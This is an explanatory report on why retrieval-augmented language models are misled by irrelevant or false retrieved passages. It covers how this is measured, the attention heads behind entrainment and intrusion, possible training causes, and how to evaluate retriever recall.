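# Over-reliance on retrieved passages in language models: causes, measurement and remedies

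## What over-reliance on retrieved passages is

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds passages that seem relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer with those passages in its prompt. Over-reliance occurs when a supplied passage changes the answer but the model should have ignored or overridden it.

*The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model is asked which movie has the song "On the Road Again". One passage in the prompt contains the answer. It describes how the song came about when the executive producer of the film *Honeysuckle Rose* approached Willie Nelson about the soundtrack. Another passage describes the song's supposed debut in a different film, *Smokey and the Bandit II*, as a popular misconception. Falcon-3-3B, a small open model with about three billion parameters, answered "Smokey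 and the Bandit II". When the researchers replaced the misleading passage with one about other Willie Nelson songs, the model answered correctly, so it could use the good passage.

The example is somewhat artificial, since a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the misleading passage on request. The passage also distracted larger models much less. On the paper's distracting-effect score, which runs from 0 to 1, it rates 1.0 for Falcon-3-3B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. But ordinary search results can be just as misleading. Llama-3.2-3B was asked when the series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network. The prompt contained a passage with the right date, April 2005, and a search result about a later English dub that reached the channel on September 29, 2007. The model gave the later date. That search result rated 1.0 for all seven models in the study, including the largest.

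### From question to answer

A typical RAG system works like this:

1. Before any question arrives, software cuts a collection of documents into passages. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, cut web pages into pieces of at most 300 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
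2. A user asks a question. The *retriever*, the component that searches the collection, turns the question into numbers too and ranks the passages by how close they lie to it. Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that compares the question with each of the best candidates and reorders them.
3. The system keeps the k highest-ranked passages, the *top-k*, and drops the rest. Five is a common choice in experiments.
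4. Software pastes those passages into a prompt, along with the question and an instruction such as "answer from the passages below".
5. The *reader*, the language model that receives all this, writes the answer.

No step in this sequence checks that the passages contain the answer. The retriever ranks passages by their resemblance to the question and returns k of them even when the collection holds nothing useful. Some of the passages that reach the reader will be *gold passages*, which contain the answer or a needed part of it. The rest are *distractors*, which do not help. Some of these are *hard distractors*, which resemble a useful passage closely enough to mislead the reader.

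The language model receives the retrieved passages and the rest of its input as one text. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) expresses this as a formula. Without retrieval, the model gives each next token x_i the probability p(x_i | x_<i), where x_<i is all the text before it. With retrieval, the probability becomes p(x_i | R(x_<i); x_<i), where R(x_<i) is the retrieved text, placed in front of everything else. The formula has no separate term for relevance, so the model can disregard a passage only through the same next-token prediction that the passage is already influencing.

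### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Yoran and colleagues hold that relevant context should improve a robust reader's performance and that irrelevant context should not hurt it. Over-reliance violates the second requirement. *Under-reliance* is the opposite error, in which the reader ignores a supplied passage that is correct and relevant. It then usually answers from its *parametric knowledge*, meaning what it learned in training.

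*HealthContradict* (2025), a study of conflicting biomedical evidence, turns the two errors into rates by comparing each answer with the one the model gives when it has no passage at all:

- Vulnerability to misleading context: of the questions the model gets right with no passage, the share it gets wrong once it has an incorrect one.
- Over-reliance on parametric knowledge: of the questions the model gets wrong with no passage, the share it still gets wrong once it has a correct one.

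Suppose a model answers 120 of 200 questions correctly without retrieved passages. If incorrect passages lead it to answer 30 of those 120 wrongly, its vulnerability is 25%. If it still answers 20 of the other 80 wrongly when given a correct passage, its over-reliance on parametric knowledge is also 25%. These names can confuse readers comparing papers, because this report uses "under-reliance" to mean "over-reliance on parametric knowledge".

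A test that measures only how often bad passages mislead a model is easy to game. A model that ignored every passage would score perfectly but be useless in a RAG system. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) therefore argues that any benchmark of this kind should include a condition with correct context, so that discounting all context counts as a failure.

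### Irrelevant, false and missing passages

Three faults go under the name of over-reliance, and they need different cures.

In the simplest case, the model uses an irrelevant passage. Yoran and colleagues asked Llama-2-13B who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*. Unaided, the model correctly named Steve Burton. It answered incorrectly after the retriever supplied a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor best known for playing a character called Cooper. The passage contained no false statements but was irrelevant to the question. Chen and colleagues measured how this fault grows with the share of useless documents, using questions about recent news so that the models could not answer from memory. GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, scored 96% on the English questions when all five documents contained the answer. Its accuracy held up fairly well for a 2023 model when three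 of the five lacked the answer, falling to 90%, but dropped to 76% when four lacked it.

Models lose much more accuracy when they take a false passage as true. Chen and colleagues also picked questions that GPT-3.5 could answer unaided 89% of the time, then replaced the answers in the documents with wrong ones. Accuracy fell to 9%, although the prompt warned that documents might contain factual errors. Newer models have the same problem. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 91.5% with no passage to 42.0% with a misleading one. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested research agents, which run several searches before they answer, and found that a single misleading document cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 81.7% to 15.7%. In a check of 100 tasks, the agent had retrieved the true evidence alongside the false every time. It also stopped searching sooner, after an average of 4.5 searches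 instead of 7.1.

It is debatable whether this is a fault in the reader. Chen and colleagues point out that retrieval assumes the documents supply knowledge the model lacks. A reader that rejected whatever contradicted its training could never use a passage to update a fact that had changed. Part of the effect also comes from the model following its instructions. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen systems under instructions that put the documents first and under instructions that allowed prior knowledge. Misleading evidence overturned correct answers more often with the documents-first wording, by 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points on average depending on the dataset. Still, retrieval leaves users worse off when it produces a wrong answer that the model would have got right without it.

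The remaining fault is answering when the needed passage is missing. Every passage in the prompt is then a distractor, and the model should either use its parametric knowledge, if the system allows that, or decline to answer (*abstention*). Chen and colleagues gave six models only useless documents and told them to say when the documents did not contain the answer. The best model declined 45% of the time in English. Another model, asked which country won the most medals at the 2022 Winter Olympics, answered Germany based on a document about the 2018 Games. *Sufficient Context* (2024) reports that all the later models tested also often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining when the context was insufficient.

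Models don't always use the passages they are given. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) told a model to answer only from the context and gave it three true but off-topic passages. The model abstained in all 147 runs. With no passages, and necessarily under a different instruction, it had answered 83.7% of the questions correctly. The off-topic passages supplied none of its answers, but the system still lost nearly everything the model knew. A better retriever would help in this case, but it would have done little for the agents in *DRNOISE*, which already had the correct information.

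### Five kinds of passage

How much harm a passage does depends heavily on its kind. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sorts context into five kinds and gives an example of each to place before the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is". The last column shows how much each example changes the model's raw score for the word "Berlin".

| Kind | What it is | Example | Change in score for "Berlin" |
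|---|---|---|---|
| Golden | Contains the answer | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| Counterfactual | States a competing answer to the same question | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |
| Related | States the same relation for a different entity | "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| Irrelevant | Makes sense, but comes from an unrelated domain | "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
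| Random | A stray word or string | "Calculator." | −0.2 |

A model assigns each possible next token a raw score, or logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. A longer irrelevant sentence, about computers performing mathematical simulations, lowered the score for "Berlin" by 2.3, almost as much as the false claim about Munich did. If all other scores stayed the same, a drop of 2.3 would cut the odds of "Berlin" against any other token by a factor of about ten. The model may still answer "Berlin" if its score was high enough to begin with. These figures are for one very easy question.

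Surprisingly, the sentence about France in the table helps even though it does not contain the answer. It seems to work by demonstrating what sort of answer is expected. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) gives a similar example. Given "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B leaned towards "love" and "football". When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the primary language of Russia is Russian, the model's top candidates shifted to "Spanish" and related words.

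Related passages can also be the most harmful kind. Chen and colleagues describe models that make mistakes on the question of who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature when given reports about the 2021 prize. By the definition above, such a report is a related passage, as is the sentence about Paris. The most likely difference is that the two years' prizes are easier to confuse than France and Germany.

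*Understanding and Mitigating Inference-Time Overreliance Using Agentic Memory* (Tang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence for that reading. It studied agents that retrieve records of their own earlier tasks, all correct when stored. With one memory system, GPT-5.6 Luna's score rose from 65.4% to 88.0% on questions where the old record still applied, but fell from 68.9% to 57.8% on questions that shared much of the record's content but needed a different conclusion. The researchers then varied the overlap between record and question. The records did little harm at low overlap and the most harm at intermediate overlap, but became helpful as the match became complete. The result also shows that the problem extends beyond document search to anything a system looks up and puts in the prompt.

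This matters when testing a real system, because a competent retriever seldom returns stray words or sentences about computers, and its mistakes look like answers. *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training* (2024) describes how to build realistic test passages from a retriever's own output. The method retrieves ten passages per question and keeps the questions with at least two gold passages. The top-ranked passage that is not gold serves as "relevant noise", in effect a candidate hard distractor. A passage retrieved for another question serves as irrelevant noise, and a gold passage with its answer swapped for a wrong one is the counterfactual. Plainly useless text may do the least harm. *IRB* (2026) tested models on questions with false premises and found that they did best when they had the relevant knowledge and the retrieved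 text was obviously unhelpful, because they then discarded the text.

### Early experiments

Researchers were studying the problem before chatbots. In *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020) tested BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, on sentences such as "Allan Sandage works in the field of" with the last word missing. BERT's first guess was right 30.5% of the time without a passage, 42.8% with a retrieved paragraph, and 63.6% with a passage chosen for its relevance. When the researchers instead supplied passages about a different subject that contained a plausible wrong answer, accuracy fell by only half a point.

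That robustness depended on formatting. BERT can take its input as two marked segments, and the half-point loss came from runs with the question in one segment and the passage in the other. When the researchers joined the two, the same bad passages lowered its score by 12.4 points. They hypothesized that BERT had learned to detect relevance crudely from a side task in its training, judging whether one piece of text really follows another. BERT accepted only 10 to 14% of the bad passages as a continuation of the question, against roughly 90% of the retrieved ones. RoBERTa, a similar model trained without the side task, was more vulnerable to bad passages. However, BERT also accepted over 95% of passages that another language model had made up for the question, and with those it did slightly worse than with no passage. A present-day prompt, with passages and question in one running text, is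 closer to the joined condition.

In 2023 Freda Shi and colleagues tested how irrelevant text affects models without using retrieval. Their test set, Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context, adds one irrelevant sentence to a school arithmetic problem. Each problem still contains the numbers needed to solve it and nothing false, yet accuracy dropped dramatically. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant information helped, as did sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built a successor that controls which distractors go into each problem. They found that distractors still significantly affected both the steps models chose and their arithmetic.

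For someone building or judging a RAG system, this suggests first measuring the retriever alone, using macro-recall (the average share of relevant passages it finds), and then testing the reader separately on passages chosen to help or mislead it. With both results, they can trace a wrong answer to the component that caused it and choose among the remedies: better filtering, different instructions, further training, or a rule for when the system should trust the passages, trust the model or give no answer. The following sections explain why models are so easily swayed, then cover these steps.

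## Why models take up whatever is in the prompt

Much of what researchers know about why models take up whatever is in the prompt comes from open models, whose internals anyone can inspect and alter. Researchers have found components in these models that copy words from the prompt regardless of relevance, and others that largely avoid unrelated text.

### Inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token in the prompt. The list starts as a code for the token itself, and each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. At the last token of the prompt, the model turns the total into a logit for every token it could produce next.

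Two kinds of component add to the residual stream. *Attention heads* move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, which add up to one, and brings over information from each in proportion to its weight. *MLPs* (multilayer perceptrons) work on one position at a time and can add information associated with the word there. *Llama See, Llama Do* describes layer i like this:

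x_mid = x_(i−1) + Σ h(x_(i−1))

x_i = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Here x_(i−1) is the residual stream entering the layer, and the sum runs over the layer's heads h. Both equations apply in the same way to tokens in a retrieved passage and tokens in the question. Each head's output is one term in this sum, so a researcher can set it to zero and see how the answer changes. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of 32 layers.

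### Contextual entrainment

Once a token has appeared in the prompt, a model gives it a higher probability of coming next, even if it has nothing to do with the question. *Llama See, Llama Do* names this *contextual entrainment*. The researchers put a short context before a question such as "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are". The context took one of four forms:

- Related: "On the inside, bananas are white."
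- Irrelevant: "The capital of Canada is Ottawa."
- Random: a single word, such as "Promotion".
- Counterfactual: "On the inside, bananas are green."

They then compared logits with and without the context, both for the correct answer ("orange") and for the word the context had introduced ("white", "Ottawa", "Promotion" or "green"). The tests covered 15 relations, such as a country's capital or a fruit's colour, and five models with up to 13 billion parameters.

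Putting a word in the context raised its probability in all five models. Such words typically start with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the context could multiply that by 10 to 100. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of a random word rose from 0.03% to 0.35% on average. An increase from such a low starting point will seldom change the answer. The correct answer's probability fell from 38% to 34% after a random word and to 35% after an irrelevant fact, but rose from 39% to 47% after a related fact. Entrainment matters more when the introduced word was already a plausible answer. Words from related sentences started at about 0.5% and reached 3%.

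False statements had a stronger effect. When the question asked for Greece's continent, "Africa" gained more from the false statement that Japan is in Africa than "Asia" did from the true statement that Japan is in Asia. Because the false statement is about Japan, the model is not choosing between the passage and what it knows about Greece.

Entrainment resembles an older finding, *induction*, in which a model completes a sequence that appeared earlier in the prompt. If a prompt contains the nonsense string "Category 40 ids node struction" and later repeats "Category 40 ids node", the model predicts "struction". Entrainment differs from induction because it doesn't require a repeated cue and its strength depends on what the context states, whereas induction is largely unaffected by meaning.

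To find the heads responsible, the researchers gave every head in Llama-3.1-8B an on/off switch. They trained the switches to widen the gap between the correct answer and the introduced word while turning off as few heads as possible. This selected 36 heads (3.5% of the total) for questions about capitals and between 30 and 110 (roughly 3 to 10%) for other relations.

In one test, the context stated that the capital of Germany is Moscow, and the question asked for the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin" and "Moscow" ranked second and fourth among the model's candidates. With the 36 attention heads turned off, they ranked 53rd and 68th. Across all the test questions about capitals, the context raised the word it introduced from an average rank of 1,757 to 38, and turning off the heads lowered it to 1,290. The model's scores on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation fell by about three points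 at most.

Five further searches for the same relation found other sets of heads that work besides these 36. Any two of the five sets had 32 to 55% of their combined heads in common, which is far more than chance would produce but low enough to suggest that different heads can do the same job.

### The intrusion pathway

Entrainment explains why an irrelevant word's logit rises, but not why the correct answer's logit falls, since one logit can rise without lowering another. Kukreja and colleagues investigated that fall in *The Intrusion Pathway*. In their example, adding even "Computers are useful" to the prompt "The capital of Germany is" lowered the logit for "Berlin", although that sentence offers no evidence for any capital.

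Over a larger set of factual questions, a short irrelevant sentence lowered the correct answer's logit in four of five models, by 0.4 to 1.5 on average, but raised it by 0.5 in Qwen2.5-7B. An irrelevant paragraph of about 100 tokens lowered it in all five, by 0.5 to 1.9. The drop levelled off at about 50 tokens of irrelevant text and was much the same when the text came after the question.

When the researchers traced the irrelevant sentence about computers through the model, they found that MLPs still add associated information at the word "Germany", so the model has not lost what it knows about Germany. But the MLPs also add associated information at "Computers", enriching irrelevant words in the same way as relevant ones.

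Some attention heads then copy words from the sentence to the last position in the prompt, where the model forms its answer. The researchers confirmed this by keeping a head's attention weights fixed but replacing the information it received from one word with information from another. The head's output shifted towards the replacement word. The paper calls this *parroting*. Like entrainment, parroting can happen without a repeated cue, but a repeated cue makes it much stronger. Without one, the copying heads kept 7 to 26% of their push towards the copied word, while induction heads kept 4% at most.

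Other heads do avoid unrelated text. The researchers studied "relational readers", middle-layer heads that pick out the answer in a golden passage. These heads gave 19 to 27% of their attention to a correct answer stated in the passage, but only about 1% to unrelated filler. This is evidence against the claim that models use everything they are given, but it is somewhat weaker than it appears because the researchers chose these heads partly for giving little attention to irrelevant text.

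The relational readers also attended strongly to a word of the right type, such as the name of a city, even when the passage did not present it as a capital. This weakness may help explain why hard distractors mislead models.

Even so, selective attention did not protect the correct answer. The researchers blocked all the heads in the middle third of the layers from attending to the irrelevant text, but this raised the correct answer's logit by at most 0.17. Replacing those heads' output at the last position with their output from a run without the text worked better. In the four models other than Qwen2.5-7B, this recovered 41 to 90% of the loss. However, it also removed 45 to 87% of the benefit of a golden passage.

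### Masking the intrusion heads

To find a more selective repair, Kukreja and colleagues gave each head an *intrusion score*:

s(h) = average of a × max(0, d_without − d_with)

Here a is the share of the head's attention that goes from the last position to the irrelevant text, and d_without and d_with are the head's direct contributions to the correct answer's logit without and with that text. If a head gives 30% of its attention to the irrelevant text and its contribution to "Berlin" drops from 2.0 to 1.5, that example adds 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 to the average. A head scores highly only if it attends to the irrelevant text and also contributes less to the correct answer when that text is present.

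The high-scoring *intrusion heads* add less support for the correct answer, "Berlin", when the prompt includes an irrelevant sentence, because they contribute less from the rest of the prompt, including the question. Their output from the irrelevant sentence itself promotes words like "Computers" and has almost no direct effect on "Berlin". A shift of attention from the question to the irrelevant sentence can't fully explain the drop, because nearly all the diverted attention in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B came from a marker at the start of the text.

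The repair blocks these heads from attending to the context. Suppose a head gives a share a of its attention to the context, and its output is P + U, where P comes from the context and U from everything else. Blocking the context removes P, and U grows to U/(1 − a) because the remaining attention weights must still add up to one. If the head gave 20% of its attention to the context, U grows by a quarter.

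The researchers masked about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, after excluding heads that help retrieve answers from golden passages. They chose the heads once, using simple factual questions, and then tested four models with seven to eight billion parameters on other tasks. These included arithmetic problems with irrelevant additions (GSM-DC and GSM-IC), questions that require two Wikipedia passages (HotpotQA), and questions about biomedical abstracts (PubMedQA).

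Recovery is the share of lost accuracy that an intervention restores. On GSM-IC, for example, irrelevant sentences cut Mistral-7B's accuracy from 66% to 38%, and the mask raised it to 51%, a recovery of 46% (13 of the 28 lost points).

| Task | Ten heads masked | Twenty heads masked | Oracle replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
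| PubMedQA | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |
| Mean | 56.9% | 30.5% | 97.6% |

Masking twenty heads recovered less than masking ten, probably because the larger set included heads that the model also needs for useful passages.

The oracle replacement swaps the residual stream at the last position, at one layer, for its counterpart from a run without the distractors, and repeats this for every token the model generates. Its 97.6% recovery shows that nearly all the damage can be reversed at that one position. It is only a diagnostic tool, since anyone who can run the prompt without distractors already knows which passages to leave out. It also worked on larger models. In a version of GSM-IC that scores only the first token of the answer, Llama-3.1-70B fell from 57.8% to 40.8% with a distractor and rose to 65.6% with the replacement. This is above its original score, so the replacement must do more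 than undo the interference.

The mask's 57% is less reliable than it looks. Counting only the conditions in which the researchers tried all three interventions, recovery on PubMedQA drops from 63% to 45%. The mask also blocks useful passages along with useless ones. In next-word tests that included both a golden and an irrelevant passage, as many RAG prompts do, masking the whole context made the correct answer less likely in three of the five models.

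Intrusion heads seem to be different from entrainment heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, 17 of the top 20 intrusion heads are in the last third of the layers, compared with 3 of the 36 entrainment heads for capitals. The two sets also have no heads in common, but this is weaker evidence, because two random sets of these sizes would share only 0.7 heads on average.

### Larger models and whole sentences

Larger models are better than smaller ones at ignoring some kinds of text in the prompt and worse at ignoring others. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured entrainment, the rise in a word's logit when the prompt introduces that word, in seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They fitted the results to a power law, E = a·N^b, where E is entrainment and N is the number of parameters. Entrainment fell with model size for false statements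 (b = −0.33) and related ones (b = −0.13), but rose for irrelevant sentences (b = +0.09) and random words (b = +0.22).

The larger models were better at resisting false statements but worse at ignoring random words. From the smallest model to the largest, the rise after a false statement shrank from 9.7 to 2.3, while the rise after a random word grew from 0.8 to 2.0. Pythia, another model family, showed the same pattern. Retrievers seldom return random words, so the improvement on false statements probably matters more in practice.

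Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested whole sentences on 26 models, mostly newer, with up to 72 billion parameters. For instance, they put "Paris is part of France." before a question about which country Tokyo is in, and measured how much more likely the model became to reply with that same sentence. Entrainment appeared here too, and generally weakened with model size, but not by much. In the Qwen3 family, putting an opinion statement in the prompt made it about 50 times more likely per token in the smallest model and nearly 30 times more likely in the largest. For false factual statements, the effect grew slightly with size, the opposite of the trend in the Cerebras-GPT models. The two studies used different measures, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

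Liu and Chu also let models write their own answers. They compared base models, trained only to continue text, with instruction-tuned versions, trained further to follow requests. The table shows accuracy with no context, with a true statement about something other than the question's subject, and with a false statement about that subject.

| Model | No context | True but off-subject | False |
|---|---|---|---|
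| Gemma-2-9B, base | 57.0% | 7.6% | 29.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, tuned | 80.8% | 74.3% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 79.4% | 44.7% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 79.2% | 73.0% | 55.3% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 67.4% | 54.4% | 38.1% |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 80.8% | 81.4% | 64.6% |

True statements about something else lowered the base models' scores by 13 to 49 points. They lowered the tuned Gemma and Llama models' scores by only six or seven points and did not lower the tuned Mistral's. False statements still lowered the tuned models' scores by 12 to 24 points. The difference between base and tuned models matters when applying the research on entrainment and intrusion, because most of it used base models, while RAG systems usually use tuned ones.

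### Shared and relation-specific heads

*Llama See, Llama Do* found that turning off the entrainment heads for capitals also reduced entrainment for other relations. For a country's largest city, this worked almost as well as turning off that relation's own heads. For company headquarters, it was much less effective. The paper still concluded that the heads are specific to a relation, because searches for different relations returned different sets. If every relation had its own heads, a repair would need a separate search for each kind of question.

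Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, found a large core of heads shared across relations in Llama-3.1-8B. They searched for heads separately for each of 19 relations and also over a mixture of them, keeping the 80 highest-ranked heads each time. Of the 80 heads from the mixed search, 75 also appeared in at least one single-relation set. On average, a single-relation set shared 33 heads with the mixed set, compared with about six expected by chance.

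The mixed set was also at least as effective as the single-relation sets. The researchers measured how much of the correct answer's lost lead over the distracting word each set restored, where 1 is full recovery and anything higher is overcorrection. The mixed set scored 1.46 and the single-relation sets averaged 1.40, while heads that the searches rarely selected scored only 0.08. Some specialisation remained, since sets chosen for a family of similar relations still scored 0.96 after the researchers excluded the shared heads.

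These scores cover only prompts where the model preferred the correct answer without the distractor and adding the distractor clearly reduced that preference. About a quarter of all prompts failed this test, including about half of the prompts about attributes such as colour and size. Some failed because the model did not prefer the correct answer even without the distractor, and others because the distractor had little effect.

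Liu and Chu likewise identified shared heads, about 2 to 4% of the total, in three model families. Turning these heads off roughly halved entrainment. But average accuracy with an off-subject statement in the context rose only from 60.7% to 64.5%, less than a quarter of the way back to the 77.5% measured with no context. This fits the evidence from the intrusion pathway that copying is only part of the problem.

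### How far the findings apply to real systems

Most of these experiments used a context of one sentence or less and scored a single next word. Several drew on the same collection of simple facts. In real use, a retrieved passage is usually much longer and may contain several plausible answers, and the model often writes whole paragraphs. The four tasks in *The Intrusion Pathway* are closer to real use, particularly HotpotQA, where the distractors are other Wikipedia paragraphs. But the head-masking results there come from base models of seven to eight billion parameters.

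Liu and Chu also searched for entrainment heads only in models of seven to nine billion parameters, although they measured probabilities in models of up to 72 billion. Masking heads requires access to a model's internals, so developers who use a closed model through an API cannot do this, and outside researchers cannot check whether the model has the same heads. For models that also take images, *ENTRAP-VL* provides 1,500 test items for entrainment but includes no measurements.

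### Does training explain it?

There is good evidence that training text rewards models for using context. A common explanation is that models also never learn to disregard context because it is nearly always relevant in that text, but this claim about relevance is false.

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) points out that an ordinary document tends to mention a concept several times or not at all. For example, the word "burstiness" appears repeatedly in that paper but never in most others. A model trained to predict the next word in such text should therefore learn that a word it has already encountered is more likely to appear again. On this view, entrainment reflects an expectation that is reasonable for ordinary documents but fails when software pastes unrelated passages into a prompt.

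Experiments support the first step of this argument, that repetition in training encourages models to use their context. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), models could solve bursty sequences either by memorising labels or by looking back at earlier examples. In that line of work, models learned to look back most readily when the training data was bursty and contained many rare items, and much later or not at all when it lacked such properties. The 2022 experiments used simple image-labelling tasks, but real text is repetitive too. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025) counted exact repeats of token sequences in Wikipedia and two collections of web text, and argues that these repeats help models learn from context.

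*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) trained models specifically to copy, using a form of attention that needs less compute than standard attention. The models became better at retrieving information from their context, but worse at modelling ordinary text when copying replaced the usual training. The researchers then tried mixing repeated sentences into normal text instead.

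Models see plenty of irrelevant context during training, which weakens the claim that training contexts are nearly always relevant. Developers usually fill a model's context window by joining documents chosen at random, as *In-context Pretraining* (2023) describes. A model may therefore have to predict the words of a news story after a page of computer code.

Training on randomly joined documents does not seem to teach models to ignore irrelevant text. In *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on the same documents arranged in different ways. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With a context window of 8,192 tokens, perplexity was 9.07 for randomly joined documents, 8.29 for similar documents joined together, and 8.08 when the model could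 see only the current document. Joining similar documents also made models better at using context and more robust to irrelevant text. Random documents may be poor practice for RAG because they rarely look relevant to the text that follows, whereas hard distractors do. None of these studies tested this explanation.

Later training is a less likely cause, since the tuned models in Liu and Chu's experiments were generally harder to distract than the base models. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) observed in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* that researchers had mostly tested models on problems where everything in the prompt was relevant, which may help to explain why the weakness went unnoticed for so long.

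The link from repetitive training text to entrainment is still a conjecture, and the link to intrusion is even more speculative. Kukreja and colleagues state that their measurements do not establish what in training produced the components they found. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on more and less repetitive text and measure both effects in each.

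## Measuring the retriever: macro-recall and how its errors reach the answer

A reader that relies on every passage in its prompt does little harm when all of them are useful. That depends on the retriever, which a builder can test without running the reader. The test needs a set of questions and, for each one, a list of the relevant passages in the collection.

### Recall, precision and hit rate

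*Recall at k* is the share of a question's relevant passages that appear in the retriever's top k. *Precision at k* is the share of those k passages that are relevant. For a test of N questions, let g_i be the number of relevant passages for question i, and f_i the number of those in the top k.

For example, with k = 5, a retriever might find the only relevant passage for question A, one of the two for question B and three of the nine for question C.

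| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-recall | (1/N) Σ (f_i / g_i) | (1/1 + 1/2 + 3/9) / 3 = 0.61 |
| Micro-recall | Σ f_i / Σ g_i | 5/12 = 0.42 |
| Precision | (1/N) Σ (f_i / k) | (1/5 + 1/5 + 3/5) / 3 = 0.33 |
| Hit rate | Share of questions with f_i ≥ 1 | 3/3 = 1.0 |

The hit rate is 1.0 even though the retriever missed half of B's relevant passages and two thirds of C's. It is a fair measure only when any one relevant passage is enough to answer the question. Precision is 0.2 on question A, although the retriever found every relevant passage, and it is highest on C, where recall is worst. Micro-recall mostly measures performance on question C, because C has nine of the twelve relevant passages.

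Macro-recall counts every question equally, which suits a system whose users each care about their own question. Its maximum can be below 1, though. In this example, five places cannot hold C's nine passages, so recall on C cannot exceed 0.56 and macro-recall cannot exceed 0.85. As an average, macro-recall can also hide a minority of questions on which the retriever fails badly. *ANN Search* (Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis, 2026) describes one remedy, which is to report the share of questions whose recall exceeds a chosen floor. With a floor of 0.4, that share is two thirds in the example.

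Calculating any version of recall requires knowing all the relevant passages, which nobody does for a large collection. Evaluators usually run several different retrievers, pool their top results and ask people to judge only those. Relevant passages that no retriever found are not counted. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls measured recall only a rough upper bound. Pooling can also be unfair to a new kind of retriever, which gets no credit for finding relevant passages that nobody judged.

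### Low recall in a legal system

A system for answering questions about Belgian law shows how low recall can be in a specialised field. Louis, van Dijck and Spanakis (2023) collected 1,868 questions that jurists had answered for the public, and 27,942 articles of legislation for the system to search, in *Interpretable Long-Form Legal Question Answering with Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*. The median question had two relevant articles, and the system gave its reader five articles per question.

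Untuned retrievers put only 15 to 17% of the relevant articles in the top five. These included BM25, a standard keyword method that scores passages by the words they share with the question, and two multilingual embedding models. Training a French embedding model on about 1,500 of the questions raised recall at 5 to 48.6% and recall at 10 to 60.6%. At 48.6%, for a typical question with two relevant articles, the reader would receive one of them and four distractors.

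Part of that gain may come from the narrow range of the questions. Only 8% of the articles were relevant to any question in the dataset, and nearly half of those came from five statutes. A retriever could improve a good deal just by learning which articles people tend to ask about.

Louis and colleagues describe the remaining shortfall as a major bottleneck for the readers. They point out that the readers almost entirely failed to identify the paragraphs that supported their answers, though they attribute some of that to the readers' tendency to make things up. When they checked ten samples by hand, they found many invented facts, dates, sources and conditions in fluent French.

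The study cannot show how much of this was due to the retriever. The readers were four models with seven billion parameters each, and they always received whatever the retriever returned. No run gave them only the correct articles. A model may have invented a condition because the relevant article was missing, or it may have done so even with the article. The automatic score can't distinguish these cases because it measures overlap with the jurist's wording rather than factual accuracy. The results are plausibly explained by a retrieval bottleneck, but confirming this would have required measuring the readers' accuracy when given only the correct articles.

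### How a missed passage affects the answer

A missed passage can leave the answer incomplete, and the passage that takes its place can make it wrong. Suppose a student asks how to end a lease, and one article gives the notice period while another gives an exception for students. If the retriever misses the exception, the reader cannot mention it. The system still fills all five places in the prompt, perhaps with an article about commercial leases that gives a different notice period. The reader may then repeat that period as if it applied to the student.

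In some systems, retrieval errors reduce accuracy almost entirely by leaving out needed information. *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) tested an agent with limited memory on questions that were impossible to answer without a stored fact. The fact reached the model for 47.3% of the questions, and the model answered 36.3% correctly. About five in six failures occurred because the fact never reached the model. Adding nine irrelevant facts to the required one lowered accuracy only from 74.7% to 73.7%.

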